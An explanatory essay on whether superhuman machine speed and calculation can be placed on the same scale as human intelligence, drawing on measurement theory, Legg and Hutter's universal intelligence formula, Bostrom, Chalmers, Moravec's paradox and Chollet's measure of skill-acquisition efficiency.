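# Whether Superhuman Speed and Calculation Belong on the Same Scale as Human Cognition

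## What it takes to put people and machines on one scale

Machines do some kinds of mental work better than any person. Calculating machines have been faster than people at multiplication for generations, and in 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call such results superhuman, a term that suggests a scale on which the machine ranks above people. Whether such a scale exists is a question about both minds and measurement.

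When a person and a pocket calculator both multiply 4,738 by 6,219, the person needs a minute or two with pencil and paper and may make a carrying error, while the calculator displays 29,465,622 almost at once. On one view, both belong on a single scale of calculating ability and the calculator is further along it, much as a car is further along the scale of speed than a runner. Another view is that they did different things that happen to produce the same digits, so calling the calculator "better at maths" is like calling a crane a better weightlifter. Or perhaps mental performance has several scales, and the calculator is far ahead on one of them and has no place on the others.

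Nobody disputes the stopwatch. People disagree about what, besides time, the stopwatch has measured.

### A shared attribute, an order and a unit

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science*, the most influential mathematical account of measurement treats a scale as a mapping from things and the relations among them onto numbers. For example, a longer rod always gets a larger number. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this idea to AI, where the things are systems and the relation is "at least as capable as". A single line of numbers can represent that relation only if the relation holds in at least one direction between any two systems and is transitive (if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C).

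A common scale for people and machines requires an attribute that both have and an agreed way to tell which has more of it. Saying how much more also requires a unit.

Putting people and machines on one scale requires an attribute that both have, which is easy to assume without checking. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are, strictly, two concepts, and that scientists may use one word for both only as long as the two methods agree. He urged them to check again whenever they applied a concept to a new domain. Extending "arithmetical ability" from schoolchildren to calculators calls for the same check. Both plainly have the attribute if it is time to a correct product, but someone would have to argue that a calculator has any mathematical ability in a richer sense that includes knowing when to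 multiply.

The usual vocabulary for order and unit comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

- An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Mineral hardness is his example: a harder mineral gets a higher number, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9, and any renumbering that keeps the order would serve as well.
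- On an interval scale equal differences also mean equal amounts. Celsius works this way, but its zero is a convention, so ratios mean nothing. 60 °C looks like twice 30 °C until one converts to Fahrenheit, where the same two temperatures are 140 and 86.
- A ratio scale adds a true zero. Length, weight and periods of time have one, and a change of unit leaves every ratio as it was.

"A million times faster" has a definite meaning because it compares two lengths of time. If a person takes 100 seconds and a chip takes a ten-thousandth of a second, the ratio is a million in seconds, minutes or years. "A million times smarter" has no comparable basis in measurement. Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and that they don't need to define zero intelligence.

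IQ illustrates the difficulty. As Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, an IQ score is based on how many standard deviations a person is from the average of human test-takers. The average is usually set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so someone two standard deviations above average scores 130, or 1.3 times the average. If the convention were 500 and 100, the same performance would score 700, or 1.4 times the average. Chen adds that a machine's rise from 50 to 55 might be a large improvement even though it looks small on a scale based on the spread of human scores.

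Not everyone accepts Stevens's scheme, but the disagreement doesn't change the fact that 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use the scheme to guide data analysis ignore long-standing criticisms of it. The physicist Norman Campbell was stricter than Stevens and denied that ordering alone counts as measurement.

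One can always create a unit of intelligence by choosing a definition that supplies one. Chen considers defining intelligence as the speed of solving 1,000 equations. This definition is simple and exact, and it makes "a million times smarter" meaningful. But it also makes a pocket calculator highly intelligent, which shows how far it is from what anyone meant by the word.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) grades the difficulty of a test item by how few people could answer it. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed, the difficulty is −log *p* to some base B. With B = 10, a tenth as many people succeed at each step up the scale. The original scales assumed a base of 10 for every ability. When Romero and colleagues estimated the bases from test data, they got about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material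 an item involves), about 17 for attention, about 5 for knowledge and about 1 for comprehension. So about a seventeenth as many people succeed after one step up in attention, but nearly as many succeed after one step up in comprehension. Without rescaling, "one step above people" would mean different things for different abilities.

These figures need some caution, because language models supplied the estimates for the world population. When the models estimated success rates that the researchers already knew, they were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning items and by 12 to 16 on an international school test. The unit is also limited because it measures how rare a result is among people, not how large it is. A man of 2.10 metres is rarer than one in ten thousand, but only about a fifth taller than average.

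*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which scores AI systems on continuing sequences and uses a language model as the reference for difficulty, proposes a test of whether an ability scale is a ratio scale. If it is, replacing the reference model should change the measured abilities only by a constant factor, as converting from kelvin to rankine does with temperatures. A high correlation between the two sets of results would not be enough, because Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures correlate perfectly even though neither scale is a ratio scale.

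### How a unit can bend a curve

Suppose that everyone agrees on the order. The lack of a unit can still mislead, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has a neat example. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists only of chess. A perfect player exists in principle, since one could search every line of play to the end of the game. Give that player an intelligence score *I* of 1, and let programs improve steadily, so that at time *t* the best program scores *I* = *t*. Progress is then a straight line that stops at 1. Now re-express the score as 1/(1 − *I*):

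| Time | Score *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |

The middle and right columns describe the same programs playing the same games. The values in the middle column approach a ceiling, while those in the right column reach infinity in finite time. If the scale is only ordinal, neither column is more correct, because 1/(1 − *I*) rises whenever *I* rises and so preserves the order, which is all an ordinal scale records.

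Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. He reasons that a program at *t* + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one at *t*, and that a program scoring 1 is a thousand times as intelligent as one scoring 0.001, not infinitely more so. This intuition is fair, but it assumes that differences and ratios of *I* are meaningful, which is what is in dispute.

A specific task can settle which scale to use. Suppose *I* is the share of problems a system solves, with failures falling at random. Then 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of problems it attempts up to and including its first failure, which is 2 for a system that solves half and 100 for one that solves 99 in 100. An examiner would probably care about the share, and an airline about the gap between failures. Both are valid measures of different things, and it is not obvious that either measures intelligence. So when a graph of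 machine ability shoots up or levels off, it helps to know what one unit on the vertical axis represents.

One also cannot infer a lead's practical effect from its size on the scale. Hutter notes that a tiny advantage might decide a contest between nearly perfect players, as split seconds do in sport.

### Speed and level

A scale for minds has to distinguish level from processing speed, which the calculator example conflates. Level is the difficulty of the hardest problems a person or machine can solve when time does not matter. Processing speed is how quickly that person or machine completes problems within its level.

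Imagine a test with 24 easy items and 6 hard ones. Nora needs 5 seconds for each easy item but can't solve the hard ones. Paul can solve every item, but he needs 30 seconds for each easy one and ten minutes for each hard one. With a two-minute limit, Nora scores 24 and Paul scores 4. With no limit, Nora still scores 24, while Paul scores 30 after 72 minutes. Which of them is better at this test therefore depends on the time limit.

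If both worked a thousand times faster, Nora would finish her 24 items in about an eighth of a second and then stop, because more speed doesn't help her solve problems beyond her level. Paul would complete all 30 in under five seconds and beat her even under the two-minute limit.

Real tests often mix speed and level. Romero and colleagues draw partly on the "fluid intelligence" test of UK Biobank, a large health study, which gives people two minutes for 13 reasoning questions. That is about nine seconds a question, so a low score may come from someone who couldn't solve the harder questions or someone who ran out of time. Psychologists have studied how closely speed and level are correlated in people, but the definitions don't require any correlation.

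Hutter uses the same distinction when he remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He also warns that the boundary is hard to draw. His chess world is an example. A very short program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfectly if time did not matter. Under the definition, its level is the highest possible, even though the search is far too large to carry out in practice. For machines, then, "when time does not matter" has to mean some generous but finite allowance of time, and the choice of allowance affects the measured level.

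### Dominance

When there are several dimensions, one party can still be ranked above another overall, without any unit, if it dominates the other. This means it is at least as good on every measured dimension and better on at least one. Checking for dominance requires only an order on each dimension, so there is no need to weigh reading against multiplication.

One system dominates another only if it is no worse at any task. A calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than a person, but it cannot follow a story or work out from a shopkeeper's question which numbers to multiply. So neither dominates the other, however fast the calculator is. Perrier raises the possibility that AI in general is like this. Where one system excels at some tasks and lags at others, there may be no single scale, only a partial order in which some pairs have no ranking.

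A weighted total would restore a ranking, but the ranking would depend on the weights. A calculator would rank above a clerk if nearly all the weight were on arithmetic, and below the clerk if the weight were spread over everything a clerk does in a day.

Dominance also depends on which dimensions are listed. If multiplication is the only one, the calculator dominates every human. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a proposal for judging claims about human-level AI, makes the related criticism that a result on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set.

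### Superhuman performance and its conditions

From here on, superhuman performance means better results than the best people achieve on a stated task, under stated conditions of time and tools. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication because it outperforms even the record holders in mental calculation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi as settled cases, and mentions arithmetic as a very narrow domain in which computers have led for a long time. Chess also has a candidate for a unit, the Elo rating, which is estimated from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score when they play each other.

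Most of these machines are narrow systems, which perform well at one task or a small family of tasks and cannot do others. Hutter observes that Deep Blue may have been the best chess player on Earth but could do nothing else. Narrowness comes in degrees. *AI as IA* (2025) describes Deep Blue as narrower than AlphaZero, Google's later program, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls systems of this kind "domain-specific" superintelligences, and uses "superintelligence" alone only for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same distinction, and considers which tasks any such claim covers and which humans the system is compared with.

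The conditions of a comparison also include tools and training. If the person can use a calculator, the gap in multiplication nearly disappears, apart from the time it takes to press the keys. Training matters most when someone wants to infer intelligence from performance. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a fair comparison of intelligence requires tasks that both parties could learn and similar built-in knowledge at the start, and that comparing the highest skill each has reached does not qualify. By this argument, a calculator can still be called superhuman at multiplication, but that skill alone does not support a claim about its intelligence.

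Time limits can change the result even for much more flexible systems. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested language models on programming contests in which entrants write code to get the best score they can. The models typically did better against people in short contests than in long ones, probably because a model can write and test many candidate programs while a person explores a few. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a rating in the top 11.8% of human contestants. People with similar ratings scored 1,600 or more on the contest's scale, a solid performance, on 56.2% of problems, while the model did so on 32.5%. The model reached 2,400, a very high mark, slightly more often than they did.

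## The case that machine speed and skill continue the human scale

People who put machines and humans on one scale usually mean something like what a teacher means by calling one pupil brighter than another, rather than skill at a single contest, and they expect machines to move up the same scale. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper usually dated 1965, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep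 it under control.

This definition is demanding because the machine must be ahead in every intellectual activity, whereas dominance allows ties. A calculator falls far short of it. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces another sentence, in which Good gave machines the advantage in "speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and people the advantage in imagination.

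Good's definition doesn't specify how long the scale is or where people fall on it. In a well-known picture, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, starts the scale much lower than people, with animals such as mice and chimpanzees. A dull person and Einstein, who seem to mark the two ends of the scale in everyday life, are almost the same point on his. A machine improving steadily from the level of a chimpanzee would then cross the whole human range quickly and keep going. The philosopher David Chalmers uses similar proportions in *The Singularity* (2010), which suggests that superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

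Both claims are about the size of gaps, but an ordinal scale gives only order. If the unit is the number of ordinary things one party can do and the other can't, such as holding a conversation, following a recipe or bargaining over a price, Einstein and the dull person are close together and the mouse is far below. The human range becomes long if the unit is rarity, as on the base-10 scale described earlier, because a feat that one person in a billion can manage is nine steps up, while one that half of all people can manage is about a third of a step up. Yudkowsky's picture is a useful reminder that people mostly compare themselves with other people, but it can't show how far apart the points are until someone chooses a unit.

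### Bostrom's three forms

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates several ways of being ahead. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is especially good at work that its members can divide up and do in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation.
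- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. It can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do tasks that other animals can't.

Bostrom connects his three forms of superintelligence, although their differences could suggest three separate scales. Each has a different "direct reach", the tasks it is good at as it stands, but they share the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a very fast mind might use its extra thinking time to design a mind of higher quality, which might then design faster hardware.

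A pocket calculator has no such indirect reach, because it couldn't design anything even if it ran a million times faster. Bostrom's claim is about systems that start with the full range of human abilities, and it assumes that enough extra time or extra minds would lead to better minds. The writer Vernor Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at very high speed suggests that this assumption may not always hold. Two systems with equal indirect reach can also differ in what they can do now, so they don't necessarily belong at the same point on a scale.

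Some of the three forms are easier to measure than others. Take the reading guide's example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel might be only a little faster than one. According to the guide, it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by ten.

More minds may not bring proportionally more results. One participant in the group's discussion reported that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. These figures are weak evidence because they come from an informal count in a comment thread, but on either explanation, progress would grow more slowly than the number of researchers.

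### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose chess world appeared earlier, give the most exact version of the one-scale view. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives a formula that assigns a number to any agent. An agent can be a program, an animal or a person pushing buttons. An environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

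The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each possible action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
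- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that one multiplies each expected reward by its weight and adds up the results. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

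The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer the simpler pattern to do better on average. They also need unequal weights of some kind, because a total weight of 1 can't be spread equally among infinitely many environments.

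The cap on total reward addresses the problem of how to weigh early rewards against later ones. One agent might soon earn about 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the first has about 900 and the second 936. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to later rewards. Legg and Hutter didn't want a separate setting for that weight in their definition, so the rewards in each environment determine it.

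A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. Its complexities and rewards are invented, and real environments would take far more bits to describe. In the first environment, the agent earns a reward for alternating between two buttons. In the second, it guesses how heavily biased coins will land, and in the third, it plays chess.

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Chess-only agent's reward | General learner's reward |
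|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Biased coins | 3 | 1/8 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Weighted total (Υ) | | | 0.030 | 0.303 |

The general learner plays chess badly, yet its total is ten times the specialist's. Even perfect chess, with a reward of 1, would raise the specialist's total only from 0.030 to 0.031, because chess contributes at most its weight of 1/64.

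Legg and Hutter's measure puts narrow and general agents on one scale, but a narrow agent may score very low however well it does its one task. They conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, below a crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. If the rules of chess changed, they point out, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

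AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, is at the top of the scale, though no computer could run it. The formula defines a common scale but doesn't establish where people fall on it. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to say what would happen in complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

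### What the formula leaves out, and what it assumes

Speed has no direct effect on the score. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that thinks about each move for a year gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a microsecond each. On this measure, a calculator scores no higher than a slower clerk who gets the same products right.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left speed out of their definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition treats using limited resources well, including time, as part of being intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. Learning from few observations does count, since an agent that needs fewer rounds to find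 a good strategy collects more reward.

Speed would matter in environments that run on a clock. In timed chess, a slow agent could lose a winning position by running out of time. If a tester included such games among the environments, fast agents would earn more in them. The clock has to be independent of the agent because, as Hutter notes, speeding up the agent and everything around it by the same factor changes nothing. The contribution of speed to the total would depend on the weight of the timed environments.

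Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) call the step from the definition to a practical test "not straightforward" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The obvious approach is to generate many environments at random, test the agent in each and weight the results.

The C-Test, an earlier relative of the measure, shows that a test of this kind can work for people. Test-takers complete letter sequences graded by a computable version of complexity. An easy item is a, d, g, j, which continues with m, and a harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g. Legg and Hutter report that people's results were intuitively reasonable and that a similar approach could measure computers and living things on the same scale. They object that the C-Test covers only passive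 prediction, where the test-taker's actions change nothing.

The weights also depend on the reference computer. Suppose chess were built into it, so that describing chess took 1 bit, while the button game took 5 and the coins 6. With the same rewards as in the table, the chess-only agent would score about 0.48 and the general learner about 0.12, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference computer can change rankings. They propose using only simple ones and expect the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But they say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

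In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but they question the preference for simplicity. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They argue that simple and complex things exist side by side throughout nature and society. Particles form molecules and planets, for example, and individual people form families, firms and nations. They also find the word "simplicity" vague.

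The charge of vagueness is weaker against this formula, since K is exact once someone has chosen a reference computer. The other objection is harder to answer. If the weights are defended as a rule for marking a test, and not an estimate of how common each environment is, then the order of the agents depends on the examiner's choice of weights, as it does with any weighted total, unless one agent does at least as well as the other in every environment.

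Dominitz and Manski describe a similar limit in decision theory. Researchers broadly agree on rejecting any option that another dominates, but there is usually no single best option among those that remain.

### Chalmers's correlated capacities

Chalmers at first argues as if one measure of intelligence applied to any system. He also assumes that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence. Later he drops the assumption that intelligence is one thing and shows how much of the argument for an intelligence explosion remains.

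His weaker version requires a self-amplifying capacity, G, meaning that a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. His example is programming ability. People must also be able to build a system with more G than they have. Finally, some other capacity that people care about, H, must rise when G rises far enough. H might be a particular kind of reasoning.

If people build a program that is 10% better at programming than they are, and each program can build another that is 10% better than itself, programming ability (G) passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. A

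 related capacity (H) may rise more slowly. If H becomes 100 times as great only when G is 1,000 times as great, reaching that level takes 73 generations.

Both steps can fail. Chalmers considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, adding only about 21% in total even if the series never ends. Or programming ability might grow enormously while the abilities people care about hardly change. Chalmers thinks intelligence, depending on how one measures it, might correlate well with a capacity to calculate but less well with a capacity for wisdom. He also warns that abilities that go together in people need not do so in machines.

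He has two replies to the worry about correlations. First, the correlations need to hold only within some type of system that people can build, not in every possible machine. Second, G need not bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to build systems that have H. For example, a brilliant programmer with no talent for music may still write a program that composes well.

Calculation is a poor candidate for G. Calculators multiply quickly, but none has designed a better calculator. People have used fast calculation to design better chips, but that also depends on engineers who understand what a chip is for. So if Chalmers is right that improving some capacity also improves many others, a machine's lead in arithmetic isn't evidence that it has that capacity.

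The choice of unit matters here, as it does in Hutter's chess world. Chalmers concedes that a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, would almost certainly show no explosion, so he considers only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence reasonably well. Hutter mostly agrees with Chalmers's analysis but complains that it avoids the question of what intelligence is.

### Jumbo jets and lamp posts

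Critics of the one-scale view often deny that any such scale exists. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly wrote in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence, especially in comparisons between species, is not well defined, "let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale". They prefer to focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

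*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated April Fools' Day, answers this kind of objection with seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and any machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others. Another is that a machine together with a human will always be larger than the machine alone.

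AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, compares intelligence to physical size. One can argue about whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, a small mammal resembling a squirrel. The group accepts that comparisons are unclear when the two parties are close, but it expects some future AI systems to be so far ahead of people that this no longer matters.

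A comparison can be meaningful even when it involves more than one dimension. A jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so we can say it is bigger without deciding how much each measurement should count. The comparison between Mozart and a tree shrew is a little less clear-cut, because the shrew is probably better at finding insects. But few people would call that an intellectual task, and Mozart is far ahead on the tasks they would include.

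Size is also easier to compare than intelligence, because most people would accept volume or weight as the deciding measure. The snake is much narrower than an adult human, but if it is roughly a cylinder, its volume is about 220 litres, around three times as large. Legg and Hutter's Υ could serve as such a measure for intelligence, but only if people agreed on how to weight the environments it covers.

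Garfinkel and colleagues mention in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", but set them aside because the predictions they are parodying concern a more general kind of largeness. A lamp post ten times as tall would still exceed humans in only one dimension. Similarly, a calculator ten times as fast, or Deep Blue with a deeper search, would still be ahead of humans in only one ability.

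A machine that can do everything people can, only faster, is a different case. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would match a human mind on every task and finish sooner, so it would dominate that mind, and the jumbo-jet reply would apply to it. But AI Futures Project wants to call the leading system smarter, and dominance through speed alone doesn't establish that. Chalmers wouldn't count the extra speed as intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula would give the fast mind and the ordinary one the same score in every environment without a clock.

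## The case that these are distinct feats

Someone can agree that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person and still deny that a calculator is even partway to being a mind. Four arguments support this denial. People often confuse them, but one can accept any of them and reject the rest, because they address different questions: whether a method that works on one task extends to others, whether tasks have a single order of difficulty, what we can infer about intelligence from skill, and whether there is any higher kind of mind for a machine to have.

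### The monkey in the tree

When a machine does something impressive, people tend to assume that the whole field has moved closer to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term coined by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. On this view, AI research has been inching along a continuum since it began, so any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

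In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies about AI, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She cites admirers who called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's description of its Watson system as a first step into a new era of computing, and claims that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a step towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle on this supposed continuum is common sense.

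The monkey does gain height, though. If the tree is 30 metres tall, the monkey has covered about one part in 13 million of the distance to the Moon, and its altitude can be measured in metres, as a rocket's can. But it can't climb higher than the top of the tree. The comparison is therefore about how far a method can go, and by itself it doesn't show that there is no common scale. It fits Deep Blue well, since a deeper search would only have improved its chess.

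Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with Mitchell's paper that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought GPT-3's few-shot learning made it misleading to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence. Given three English words, each with its French translation, GPT-3 could often translate a fourth without further training, while the same examples would have been useless to Deep Blue.

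Later models have strengthened Ngo's reply. General-purpose systems that write software, answer legal questions and play unfamiliar games grew out of GPT-3's method of predicting text, with a great deal added. Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-3 was therefore a step towards something much more general than itself. People still dispute whether the same path leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of a human mind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) found OpenAI's latest model impressive but not proof of AGI, and he expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

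### Two orders of difficulty

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described this pattern as "easy things are hard". It is known as Moravec's paradox, and it means that ranking tasks by difficulty gives a different order for machines than for people.

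Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving depend on a billion years of evolution, and work so well that people don't notice them. Deliberate reasoning, he argued, is newer and less developed, so it feels like effort. According to Mitchell, people keep making this mistake because they judge a task's complexity by how hard it feels to them. Her example is AlphaGo's developers, who called Go one of the most challenging domains. Marcus pointed out that charades, which children enjoy, is much harder for a machine than Go.

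A single scale can't work if people and machines differ in which tasks they find harder. Suppose that every task has a difficulty, and that a person or machine succeeds if and only if their ability is at least as great. A toddler can cross a cluttered room but can't play draughts, so crossing the room must be the easier task. The order is reversed for a computer of the 1980s, which could play draughts but couldn't cross the room. No assignment of numbers fits both cases. One could still average the results into an overall score, but nobody could tell from it which tasks the machine could do.

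This is like the case of the calculator and the clerk, where neither is better at everything. Moravec adds a pattern that suggests where the reversals will occur. They can occur between surprisingly similar tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, describes an example in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. People shown a small number of points on a map are very good at finding a short route through all of them. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the crude rule of always going next to the farthest point. For a program that checks every possible route, the two tasks are equally hard.

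The order of tasks by difficulty for machines has changed a good deal. In the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) called Moravec's asymmetry surprisingly resilient, despite considerable progress on perception and movement. That same year, Mitchell still counted holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but chatbots now do it routinely.

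Ngo noticed that the paradox could also support the opposite conclusion, since mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go did. One reply is that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese news report from September 2026, says Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. That result supports Ngo's suggestion for problems that have already been set, but deciding which problems are worth setting is a different task, which the score doesn't measure.

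### Skill and the learning of skills

Chollet thinks that people and machines can be compared, but that the usual comparisons measure the wrong thing. He argues that chess champions seem clever because nobody is born knowing chess, so they must have learned it with abilities that also help with learning other things. Their skill is evidence of those abilities. A machine may have acquired the same skill in some other way, in which case its skill isn't evidence that it has them.

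He describes two other ways. One is built-in knowledge. An engineer can study a type of puzzle from an intelligence test, work out how to solve it and write the solution as a program. The program will pass the test, but the intelligence was the engineer's. The other is data. A program could have a huge table of situations in a video game, each paired with a good action. Faced with a new situation, it would find the most similar one and copy the action. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but adding entries wouldn't make it any better at handling situations unlike those in the table.

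Developers with unlimited knowledge or unlimited data can make a program reach any level of skill at a task, even far above the best people, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. Chollet's main real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

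Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

task value × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The measure then averages over the tasks in a stated range, giving less credit to systems that reach the required skill only some of the time. The last three terms are amounts of information, expressed as fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

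- Built-in knowledge is the share that the system has at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner may need the same information more than once.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from the starting system together with the simplest program that does perfectly in training. The system has to bridge this gap itself.

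Here are three invented systems that all reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1:

| System | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Calculator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Chollet's measure of intelligence, a calculator scores zero for multiplying perfectly, because its makers built in the whole solution and left it nothing to learn. Running a million times faster wouldn't raise its score, because the basic formula leaves out speed, though Chollet says terms for time, computation or energy could be added where they matter.

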